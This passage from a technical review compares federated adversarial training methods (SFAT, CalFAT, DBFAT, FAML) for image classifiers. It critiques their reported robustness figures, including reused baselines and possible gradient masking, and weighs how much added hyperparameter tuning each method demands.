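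The comparison with other methods has several weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 at a concentration of 0.05, FAML leads CalFAT by 5.8 points under PGD but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. At two levels of skew, all the baseline figures for CIFAR-10 match, to two decimal places, those that Chen and colleagues published four years earlier, so Hossain and colleagues seem to have reused them rather than tuned the baselines again. One table of accuracies under twenty-step PGD also includes figures that Chen and colleagues had reported for FGSM.

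FAML's result under the basic iterative method (BIM) also looks suspect. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and is nearly the same attack as PGD without a random start. Yet FAML's accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 setting is 45.0% under BIM, 37.4% under FGSM and 35.3% under PGD. As with Dang and colleagues' PGD figures, the cause may be gradient masking or a faulty attack. AutoAttack is the safer measure here, and FAML's accuracy under it is 26.5%. The supplement and project page compare FAML only with other federated methods.

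The main new setting, λ_out, controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The best value was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, and clean accuracy dropped sharply above 0.7. The best values are close enough to suggest a default. The additional learning rate for the outer update varied more, from 0.007 to 0.03 across the same four datasets.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, also from 2026, is about transferred attacks. A defence can succeed against these without changing white-box accuracy, so the paper's results would have to include white-box attacks to count as progress on the robustness gap.

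### Whether there is less to tune

A federation that adopts one of these methods still has to choose the settings discussed in the earlier sections, along with some new ones.

| Method | New settings | Adversarially trained centralised baseline | Effect of the new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFAT | α, K̂ | Yes, on three datasets | Relative weights of 1.2 and 1.4 differ by less than 1.5 points |
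| CalFAT | δ | None | No published test of δ |
| DBFAT | β | None | Up to 27 points of robust accuracy on MNIST |
| FAML | λ_out, a second learning rate, the mask and the moving average | None in the supplement or on the project page | Sharp loss of clean accuracy when λ_out exceeds 0.7 |

CalFAT is the only one of the four that clearly reduces tuning. Each client calculates its correction from its own class counts, which never leave the client, and the server needs no extra messages. Calibration also made training work on SVHN at settings where the plain method failed. But it corrects only for skewed labels, not for differences in how clients' images look.

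SFAT moves some of the sensitivity to α, but a poor choice of α does little harm. A value close to zero gives plain averaging, and a relative weight of 1.2 raised robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. SFAT's recommended tuning procedure is to raise α gradually until performance drops. On FE-MNIST, trying three values this way would take 7,500 rounds. A federation that can't run that many would do better to fix the relative weight at 1.2 and use its runs to tune the learning rate.

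DBFAT shifts the tuning problem to β and may make it worse. A federation that can measure only clean accuracy cannot detect the 19-point drop in robust accuracy on MNIST between β = 1.5 and β = 2. FAML's narrow range for λ_out is more encouraging, but its second learning rate has to suit the data, and the penalties backfire if the mask doesn't work.

Clients can't tune most of these settings alone. With only one client, SFAT's weights have no effect, and the shared model in DBFAT and FAML contains nothing from other clients. The remaining option is to tune on simulated federations with public data, where trying three values of α and two of K̂ would make a full grid six times as large.

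For a federation with skewed labels, CalFAT's calibrated loss is the easiest change to try first, followed by a low SFAT weight. One run can use both, since CalFAT changes the clients' loss and SFAT changes the server's average. The combination needs its own test, because calibration lowers the loss of clients with skewed labels and so affects which clients SFAT gives more weight. Either change should be compared under AutoAttack with plain averaging that has had as many tuning runs.
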